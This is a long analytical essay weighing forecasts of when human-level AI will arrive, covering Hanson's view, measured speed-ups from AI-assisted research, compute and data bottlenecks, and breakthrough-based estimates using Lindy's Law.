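In *When will computers be smarter than humans*, Hanson says artificial general intelligence probably won't arrive until 2150. He recalls leaving graduate school for Silicon Valley in 1983 because new demonstrations had convinced him that AI was close, and concludes that people are bad at judging how far the field has to go. This is a fair lesson, but it also weakens surveys that ask researchers for such judgments, including his own. In Info-Tech Research Group's *Robin Hanson*, a 2026 interview, he says that bursts of excitement about AI have come roughly every 30 years for over a century, and that he doesn't think the current one is the last.

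He also gives a reason unrelated to AI research. He expects innovation to follow the size of the economy, so he thinks falling birth rates will bring it almost to a halt for centuries. On Overcoming Bias, he estimates that roughly 60 to 90 years' worth of innovation at familiar rates will come before this pause, and writes that reaching human-level AI by then will be "quite a challenge". The Overcoming Bias post *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* puts the start of the decline about 40 years away and describes human-level AI before then as an off chance. This is hard to reconcile with the date of 2150, which would fall in the middle of the pause.

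His central case is 73 years' worth of innovation. At 5 to 10% of the distance every 20 years, that would cover another 18 to 37%, so AI would still be far short of human level and could not reach it until growth resumed. If the 36-year figure from the larger survey is closer to the truth, human-level AI would arrive around 2056, before the decline began.

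## How fast small improvements can be made

Hanson's forecasts assume that improvements in AI will keep coming at roughly their past pace, or at a pace tied to the size of the economy. If human-level AI needs a fixed number of small improvements, the wait is that number divided by the number researchers make each year. If 10,000 remain, a field of 100 researchers who each make one every two years would need 200 years, while a field of 2,000 who each make one a year would need five years.

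Small improvements can take fairly little work. In the contest to train a small language model quickly, frequent contestants thought a 1% gain took about 16 hours of work. A 100-fold gain is about 460 steps of that size. One person could make it in less than four years of full-time work if the steps never got harder, but in most technologies they do get harder.

### What sets the rate

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the pace of AI research as a function of the number of researchers, how much AI systems add to their work, and how much compute is available for experiments.

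Adding researchers speeds up progress less than proportionally if they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. Economists usually assume that the rate of improvement is proportional to the number of researchers raised to some power λ. Ten times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast if λ is 1, but only about 3.2 times as fast if λ is ½. Independent small improvements should be fairly easy to make in parallel, since one team can clean up training data while another tunes the optimiser. But their gains may overlap when combined, as they did in the ablation experiments.

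Experiments use most of the research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and another that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of developing a model. If companies spend their money efficiently, an input's share of spending is a rough measure of how strongly output responds to it. With a share of one third, doubling every researcher's productivity multiplies total research effort by 2^(1/3), an increase of about 26%. To double research effort through productivity alone, researchers would have to become eight times as productive. This calculation is reliable only for small changes, because nobody knows how well extra thinking can replace experiments, and one attempt to measure this was inconclusive.

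### When ideas get harder to find

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues studied the productivity of research in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). In their best-known example, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by 2014 keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. There were about 21 doublings in that time, so each took roughly 14% more research effort than the last. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling would instead have taken 14% longer than the last, and ten doublings would have taken about 39 years rather than 20.

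Smooth progress in performance can therefore depend on steep increases in effort, and AI seems to be an extreme case. By Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures, the efficiency of training methods triples every year, as do staff and experimental compute. If so, each doubling of efficiency needs twice the research effort of the one before, compared with 14% more for chips.

Their basic model, which they take from Jones, shows what would happen if effort stopped growing. If A is the efficiency of the methods and L is research effort, A improves at a rate proportional to

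L^λ × A^(1−β)

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Steady tripling of both effort and efficiency requires β to equal λ. If effort then stays fixed, a gain by a factor of F takes (F^β − 1)/(β × ln 3) years:

| How the rate responds to effort | Time for a 100-fold gain if effort keeps tripling | Time if effort stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion (λ = 1) | 4.2 years | 90 years |
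| As the square root (λ = ½) | 4.2 years | 16 years |

The ideas left to find are the same in both columns. Anyone who extends the recent trend assumes that effort will keep growing as it has, and human effort can't do that for long. If a company with 1,000 researchers tripled its staff every year, it would have 59 million after ten years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expect growth in both staff and training compute to slow, which would slow progress unless AI makes up the difference.

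### Giving the small steps to AI

Small, well-specified improvements may be the easiest part of research to automate. For example, a researcher can test a new filter for training data by training one small model with it and one without, then comparing their scores. The test takes few resources and gives a numerical result, a failed attempt does little harm, and thousands of AI agents can try different filters at once. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, and to help less with new model designs, which take more resources to check.

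The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a similar point about the September 2026 experiment in which better data contributed more than better model designs. He said many past data improvements look like ones automated researchers could find just by training models on different data and seeing how they perform.

Hanson's premise about innovation could support an early date for human-level AI, which would undercut his own argument. If AI needs thousands of modest improvements and few deep insights, much of the remaining work may be the kind that AI can take over soonest. But this applies only to improvements that can be tested quickly. Many of the small innovations Hanson has in mind come from people using a technology over the years, like the refinery workers who learned to run their plants better. AI agents in a data centre can't speed up that experience.

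Results so far mostly fit this division. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in developers' own tests, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem but rarely solve complex debugging problems.

In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. In a November follow-up, OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished researchers' tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate was 46% in October, up from 23% in March.

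That is fast improvement, though people still had to step in more than half the time. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so the figure could rise because they have learned what suits the agents, or fall because they have become more ambitious. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The second result is a little surprising, because making models cheaper to run is one of the areas where Cunningham and colleagues expected AI to help most. It suggests that agents can struggle even with tasks whose results are easy to check.

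Automating only some kinds of improvement can also produce a burst of progress that soon runs out. If half the cost of training comes from a process AI can improve and half from one it can't, making the first process 100 times as efficient cuts the total cost by slightly less than half. Some improvements also have a natural limit. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, no number of agents can make it more than twice as efficient.

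### Measuring the speed-up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct measurement so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

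METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
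| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

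Doubling the overall pace requires methods to improve more than twice as fast if growth in compute doesn't also speed up. The Epoch index rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute, so the contributions of compute and better methods add up on a log scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of 4 to 5 times a year. At 4.5 times a year, compute contributes ln 4.5, or 1.50, and methods that improve threefold a year contribute ln 3, or 1.10. To double the total of 2.60 without faster growth in compute, methods have to contribute 3.70, which means improving 3.4 times as fast. Even a 1.4-fold increase in the overall pace, METR's lower figure, requires methods to improve about twice as fast. These are industry averages and may not fit Anthropic, but they are a reason to take the lower half of METR's range seriously.

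Staff surveys don't easily account for such a large change. According to Cunningham and colleagues, technical workers surveyed by METR reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's staff reported about 4 times. Taken literally, the larger figure means Anthropic would value its AI only as much as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, considers this very unlikely. And if salaries are a third of research costs, even a fourfold gain in productivity increases total effort only about 1.6 times. Either AI is also saving a lot of experimental compute, or the index overstates the acceleration, or the cost-share calculation breaks down for changes this large.

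Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates from this that if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output. For instance, if output rises as the square root of the amount of code, eight times as much code means 2.8 times as much research. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and agents could easily be writing more lines to do the same job.

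AI could contribute a lot to research without making the trend any steeper. If ideas are getting harder to find, keeping the trend steady takes growing effort, and AI could be supplying more of that effort each year. Human-level AI would still arrive sooner than it would have without this help, but a forecast that extended the old trend would already include the benefit.

### Whether the pace will keep rising

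A single doubling of the pace halves the wait, which still leaves Hanson with a long one. Continued acceleration would make a much larger difference. The table starts from twice the earlier pace and treats 36 and 372 years, the medians from the two surveys of researchers, as distances measured at that earlier pace:

| Distance at the earlier pace | Wait if the pace stays at twice the earlier one | Wait if it also doubles every year |
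|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5 years | 2.2 years |
| 36 years | 18 years | 3.8 years |
| 372 years | 186 years | 7.0 years |

If the pace keeps doubling, the disagreement between Hanson and his critics about the distance to human-level AI matters little, because a distance 37 times as long would take only about three times as long to cover. But one year of doubling is weak evidence that the pace will keep doubling for another seven years.

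Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for AI progress to accelerate without any growth in human staff or compute, each extra point on the Epoch index would need to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best models gained 16 points. If AI had no effect on productivity at the start of that period and quadrupled it by the end, productivity rose by a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or about 9%. Because this is below 15%, and the fourfold figure is probably too high, they conclude that progress isn't yet accelerating by itself.

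That 9% is an average over a period in which the benefit was probably growing. Suppose the first doubling of productivity took 12 points and the second took 4. The gain per point would then have risen from 6% to 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the figure has been rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

### Limits from compute and data

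More ideas won't bring human-level AI sooner if developers can't use them. On Gundlach and colleagues' account, most of the benefit of recent methods appeared only as training runs grew. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which capability equals

min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Making the methods ten times as good changes nothing, because there isn't enough compute to take advantage of them. Raising compute tenfold as well makes the system 100 times as capable. In this world, an army of automated researchers could fill a library with good ideas without moving the arrival date by a day.

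The truth is probably less extreme. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that methods might improve half as fast if training compute stopped growing. Based on the earlier figures, overall progress would be 42% faster if automation doubled the rate of all improvements in methods while compute kept growing as before. It would be 21% faster if automation could double only the half that doesn't depend on scale.

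Past methods may also have depended on scale because researchers expected compute to grow and looked for ideas that would exploit it. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for ideas that work with the compute they already have, but nobody knows how many such ideas exist. Compute may well become scarcer, since companies need power, money and permission to build data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

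Data could be a bottleneck too. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks this is plausible before AI can do AI research, but doubts that a lack of data would stop progress after that. There is plenty of data on coding, but much less that demonstrates good research judgement. Skills that models learn through reinforcement learning still transfer poorly to other tasks, so developers may have to record researchers' screens or build practice environments for most parts of a researcher's job.

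Until AI reaches human level, people have the skills it needs to learn, and companies can pay them for demonstrations. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models. To surpass the best experts, AI has to produce better examples than anyone can give it, which Forethought expects to be harder. The more relevant limit on when human-level AI arrives is therefore the time it takes to collect data on thousands of different jobs. This is another long list of small improvements, but it depends on the cooperation of people outside AI companies. A method that learned from as few examples as a person does would make most of this data collection unnecessary.

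### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project gives one of the earliest dates of any forecast based on gradual progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. They define this roughly as AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers, even if those researchers were the best in the world. All the forecasters think it will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is a higher standard than human-level AI, although they also describe it as automating all white-collar work, which excludes many physical jobs.

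They reached the 2027 date by several routes:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending recent growth in "research taste", or skill at choosing what to investigate | July to September 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's benefit to research per index point | July to December 2027 |
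| Their full model, restricted to runs in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first four methods extend gradual trends and require no large discovery, so the forecast is compatible with Hanson's premise. Hanson and the AI Futures Project disagree about how many small innovations remain and how quickly people and machines can make them.

The methods agree more closely than independent ones would, because they rely on much of the same recent evidence, some of it from a single company. Lifland and colleagues say METR's report influenced them most, and they read it as showing that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast. If the overall speed-up is instead 1.4 and AI causes 80% of it, then AI makes progress about 1.3 times as fast.

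The last row has a further problem. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Such an unlikely result could mean that the model's fastest scenarios are correct, or that the model is wrong, in which case keeping only the runs that match what happened doesn't help much. Lifland and colleagues looked for explanations but reached no firm conclusion.

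The AI Futures Project's forecasting record is mixed but respectable. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, and by July 2026 they had raised this figure to about 75%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the new forecast but thinks it is too confident. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, although the AI Futures Project is urging companies to slow it.

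## Arrival dates if another breakthrough is needed

The AI Futures Project's forecast, like most forecasts of an early arrival, extends trends in large language models (LLMs) and the systems companies build on them. If this kind of AI can't reach human level even with further improvement, those trends will level off before then, and the arrival date will depend on when someone finds what is missing. That breakthrough could come as soon as next year, so needing one doesn't mean human-level AI must be far away, though sceptics often conclude that it does. People who think a breakthrough may be needed give arrival dates from 2028 to 2050.

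### One learning algorithm or many tools

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core, that nobody has discovered it, and that LLMs lack it. His evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units, and Byrnes regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out random and learns from experience. The instructions for building the brain have to fit in the genome, so they can't be very long. Yet humans have used this one design to invent farming, science and rockets, which have no obvious connection with the tasks our ancestors faced on the savannah.

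He thinks companies use huge amounts of compute and engineering to make up for the missing algorithm, and that someone who had it would need little of either. He guesses that training a human-level system would take about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, a thousandth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4. Ten of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips running at full speed could do that in just over three weeks. If he is right, the arrival date of human-level AI depends almost entirely on when someone finds the algorithm, and a shortage of chips or data centres would hardly delay it.

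Hanson thinks intelligence consists of many tools, most of them useful for a limited range of tasks. He told AI Impacts that most of the value of what people learn at school and at work lies in specific tools, and he expects the same of minds. For intelligence to be simple, it would need to have few pieces, say ten rather than 100,000, and each would have to be big. He grants that researchers may have found only small pieces because they haven't reached the "mother lode", but he sees little reason to believe in one. He suspects that people picture intelligence as whatever made the mathematician John von Neumann brilliant, and so expect a few elegant principles. He says companies and animals compete through many small advantages.

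Byrnes and Hanson both compare humans with chimpanzees. Byrnes points out that not much evolution separates the two. Hanson, who attributes human success to modest improvements in an ape's brain, adds that the two kinds of brain look much the same in fine detail. But we would expect small differences whether apes already had most of a general algorithm or most of a large set of tools, so the comparison can't settle the argument.

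The human genome's three billion letters hold about 750 megabytes of information, which is far too little to specify everything an adult knows but enough for thousands of separate tricks. Its size therefore also doesn't settle whether intelligence depends on one general algorithm or many such tricks. Byrnes's better evidence is that children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with a new sign language. Accumulated culture can't explain that, although the language took successive groups of children to develop. But a specialised tool for grammar would explain it about as well as a general algorithm would.

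The two views are also more compatible than they look, because a simple learning algorithm could produce a mind full of specialised tools. We could then infer little from the number of tools in the finished mind about how many innovations researchers need. LLMs are a partial example, since one training process gives them thousands of skills that nobody programmed separately. This counts against Hanson's view if he means that people must build the tools one at a time.

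The algorithm may not work as soon as someone has the central idea. One respondent to Byrnes argues that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, yet they took many years of research and development. The respondent also expects a crude version of any new approach to come first, running on far more compute than the finished version needs. On this view, the first system able to automate large parts of AI research would arrive more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a single gaming chip. Large data centres would therefore bring the arrival date forward even if the best algorithm didn't need them.

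A simple idea can also be hard to find. Byrnes's examples include wheels on suitcases, which people could have had many years earlier, and the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that remained open despite a $1 million prize. The problem dates from 1859, and a proof made with AI settled it in November 2026. The long delay supports his point that an important idea can take a very long time to find. But AI's part in the proof is some evidence against his prediction that LLMs will help find the next approach only in the way that search engines and other ordinary research tools do.

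### What might be missing

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks AI needs to learn from the physical world. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reports his comparison between an LLM and a four-year-old. An LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (pieces of text, each about a word long). At three bytes each, that is up to 90 terabytes. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with about 2 megabytes a second passing through the optic nerve:

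16,000 × 3,600 × 2 MB ≈ 115 terabytes

LeCun's conclusion that text alone can never produce human-level AI relies on counting bytes, which are a poor measure of what a learner gains. Most of what a child sees is nearly identical to what it saw a moment before, and children born blind receive almost none of this data but still grow up with human-level intelligence. Developers already train models on images and video. A lack of visual data would be easy to fix, because 100 terabytes of video fits on a handful of hard drives. AI may instead lack a way to learn as much from that data as a child does.

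His point about robots is harder to dismiss. Fortune (2026) quotes him saying that AI can pass the bar exam and write code, but we still have no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares its reporter, who learned to drive in little more than 50 supervised hours, with Waymo's self-driving system, which has covered over 200 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has had about 130,000 times as much practice. This exaggerates the gap in learning speed, because a teenager has already spent years learning how objects move, and Waymo's cars didn't need all those miles to learn to drive. Even so, the gap is large enough to leave plenty of room for a better learning method.

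LeCun considers the LLM approach essentially a dead end, according to Brown University (2026). He proposes instead a *world model*, a system that predicts what will happen after an action and can therefore plan. His company, AMI, has raised about $1 billion to build one, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

An executive at another start-up told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are roughly equivalent to GPT-2. GPT-2 is seven years old, so if world models improve at the pace language models did, they would reach the level of today's LLMs around 2033. They could get there sooner, since the chips, engineers and money are already in place. But they need videos of people doing ordinary tasks, which are much harder to collect than text. Nobody knows yet whether world models will improve with scale as reliably as language models have.

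Other researchers favor different approaches. David Silver, who led work on reinforcement learning at Google's DeepMind, has raised over $1 billion to build systems that learn entirely from their own experience instead of imitating people. Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, wants to combine language models with explicit concepts and rules that a system can revise. Scott Alexander writes in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of LLMs, also expects the first human-level systems to combine deep learning with something else.

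If each of these researchers has found a real gap, human-level AI will arrive only after the last gap is closed. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six problems: hierarchical planning (breaking a goal into steps and smaller steps), continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. If people work on all six at once and each takes ten years on average, independently of the others, the last solution would arrive after about 25 years on average. But the problems probably aren't independent. A method that learned well from a few examples would likely generalise better too, and might solve several of the six problems at once. The essay's claim that LLMs have made no progress on any of the six is also hard to reconcile with the 2026 results on unfamiliar puzzles and long software tasks.

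Continual learning, the ability to keep learning while in use, is the gap people mention most often in the replies on Astral Codex Ten. Some agree with Byrnes that it can't be added to a system trained mainly to imitate. Others think the obstacle is practical, because companies replace their models every few months and a customer whose copy had learned on the job would have to start again with each upgrade. One person points out that an AI that learned 100 times more slowly than a person would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations where a person needs five or ten, which would make it useless to most employers. If so, many small gains in learning speed could look like a breakthrough once they made such a system worth using.

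### Early and late dates from people who expect new ideas

Byrnes usually says the next approach is probably 5 to 25 years away, which from 2025 means 2030 to 2050. He expects superintelligence within about two years of the new approach showing clear promise. He defends the early date by noting that LLMs went from not existing to GPT-4 in five years. For the late date, he says nobody can confidently rule out a search that lasts until 2050. He calls both numbers rough guesses.

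Demis Hassabis, a founder of the lab that became Google DeepMind, gives much earlier dates. Transformer reports that in 2026 he put the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50%. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that in April of that year he thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was very likely within five years. By June his range was three to five years, and in October it was two to three, or about 2028 to 2029.

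Demis Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes his proposed test, in which developers would train a system only on knowledge from before 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hardly any person could pass, so this is a much higher standard than human-level AI. Someone who thinks a system could pass by 2029, but that big ideas may still be missing, must expect any missing ideas to come quickly.

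Someone can believe that human-level AI needs a missing approach and still expect it to arrive gradually. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that LeCun took this position in Seoul in October 2026. He said that AI needs a completely new kind of system, but also that it advances gradually in many fields and can't suddenly produce something with superhuman powers. He and Byrnes agree that LLMs aren't enough, but they disagree almost completely about what will happen after someone finds the alternative.

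### Estimating the wait from the time since the last breakthrough

In May 2026 Alexander tried to put numbers on the wait without knowing what the breakthrough will be. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. Suppose the last advance of the required size came T years ago, and that the present is equally likely to fall at any point between that advance and the next. The remaining wait exceeds t years only if the T years so far make up less than T/(T + t) of the whole interval, and the chance of that is

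T/(T + t)

His list of landmark advances gives several possible values of T:

| Last advance of the required size | 25% chance of another within | Even chance within | 25% chance of waiting more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformers, 2017 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer neural networks, 1967 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

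Alexander concentrates on the middle two rows because most sceptics think the field went wrong with LLMs, not with deep learning or neural networks. He says that even if human-level AI needs another advance as big as one of those, there is a 25% chance it will come within three to five years, about as long as people who expect no breakthrough think human-level AI will take. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks needing a new approach makes human-level AI too distant to worry about.

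But the same formula gives an equal chance of waiting more than 27 years if the missing idea is as big as the transformer, and more than 48 years if it is as big as deep learning. Someone who quoted only those figures could use Alexander's method to argue that human-level AI might easily arrive after 2050.

The choice of landmark moves the even-chance date from 2028 to 2085. That choice also depends on hindsight. Few people in 2017 knew that the transformer would be a landmark, so the next one may already have been published. The full list gives a slower pace than the latest gap does, with three advances at least as big as the transformer in the roughly 70 years after the first neural networks, or one every 23 years. If that average rate stays constant, there is a 12% chance of another within three years, about half of Alexander's figure, and the chance of another reaches 50% after 16 years.

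A new approach also needs time to develop. Alexander notes that ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he thinks most of that time was spent scaling up, which companies wouldn't have to repeat. If the next approach took five years anyway, the chance of a finished system within ten years, using the transformer as the landmark, would fall from 53% to 36%. This is still optimistic because it assumes that the new approach reaches human level within those five years, which LLMs haven't done in the nine years since the transformer.

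### More researchers

The number of AI researchers has grown very quickly, so the years since 2017 contain far less research than the same number of years from now on will. We can allow for this by measuring the wait in research effort instead of years. The chance of waiting more than t years is then E/(E + F), where E is the effort since the last breakthrough and F is the effort over the next t years. With the transformer as the landmark:

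| Yearly growth in effort | 25% chance within | Even chance within | 25% chance of waiting more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| 10% | 1.8 years | 4.8 years | 10.5 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 3.2 years | 6.7 years |

Even 10% growth brings the late end forward by more than 16 years. The calculation assumes that a given amount of effort is as likely to produce a breakthrough now as in 2017. If ideas get harder to find as a field advances, the growth may only keep the pace steady. Alexander thinks this has usually happened, with the time between advances staying roughly constant as fields grow. He expects advances in AI to speed up, though, because the field's growth has no precedent in science, so he treats his original figures as an upper bound on the wait.

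That holds only if the new researchers are working on approaches that could lead to the breakthrough. Most work on improving LLMs, and Alexander himself says that leading companies won't risk other approaches while scaling still works. LeCun and Silver, who are pursuing other approaches, have about a billion dollars each, while Alexander counts hundreds of billions invested in an industry that relies on LLMs. If human-level AI requires an idea from outside that industry, the effort to find it may have grown much more slowly than the field.

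Alexander thinks this would change soon after progress stalled. He expects that companies would spend a few confused months trying proposals they already have, and that progress would then resume from where it stopped. A few months seems too short. The transformer's advantage over the older design was modest in small experiments and became enormous only with scale, so companies may have to build large versions of several proposals before they can tell which one works. His own list also has a 43-year gap, from 1967 to 2010.

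AI might find the missing idea itself. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, told Transformer that a scaled-up LLM "might invent a way to solve continual learning, because it's a researcher", although he doubts this will happen soon. LeCun said in Seoul that current AI mostly reproduces what people already know, but he made an exception for mathematics and software development. That concession helps the argument, because much of the search for a better learning algorithm consists of those two things.

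### If one breakthrough isn't enough

Alexander's formula gives the wait for one new approach, while Hassabis thinks there may be two big ideas left. Lindy's Law can be extended to cover this. The formula T/(T + t) also results from assuming that breakthroughs come at a constant average rate and estimating that rate only from the T years without one. If the same unknown rate applies to both breakthroughs, and the second has to follow the first, the chance that both come within t years is

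[t/(T + t)]²

If two ideas as big as the transformer are needed, the chance of having both within three years is 6%, compared with 25% if only one is needed. The chance of having both reaches 25% after nine years, 50% after about 22 years and 75% after 58 years. If both ideas have to be as big as deep learning, these times are 16, 39 and 103 years.

These figures can be combined with Hassabis's 50%. Suppose the other half divides equally between one missing idea and two, each as big as the transformer. The chance that people have everything they need within three years is then

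0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.06 ≈ 58%

Nearly all of this comes from the possibility that no further breakthrough is needed. His forecast of two to three years is therefore consistent with his doubts, but he can't be very confident in it unless he expects breakthroughs to come much faster than they have in the past.

Davidson's 2021 report, which starts from a guess at how likely AI research was to succeed in its first year, leads to far longer waits. In his central case that chance was 1 in 300. After n years of failure, his method gives a chance of waiting more than t further years of

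(n + 299)/(n + 299 + t)

This is Alexander's formula with a different T. Counting from 1956, n is now 70, so T is 369 years instead of 9 or 16, and the chance of success in the next ten years is 2.6%. Alexander's method gives a 38 to 53% chance of a new approach in the same period. Including versions that counted research effort and computing power instead of years raised Davidson's overall estimate, made in 2020, to about 8% by 2036, which is still far below Alexander's figures.

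The two estimates differ so much because Davidson estimates the wait for human-level AI, which has never been achieved, and deliberately ignores how capable AI has become. Alexander estimates the wait for one more advance of a kind that has happened before. If he applied Lindy's Law to human-level AI instead, 70 years without success would give an even chance of arrival by 2096.

His early dates therefore hold only if one more advance about as large as past ones is enough. By the sceptics' own account, deep learning and the transformer were both advances of that size, and neither was enough. This is a reason to take the two-breakthrough figures seriously, although each advance may also have reduced the number still needed.
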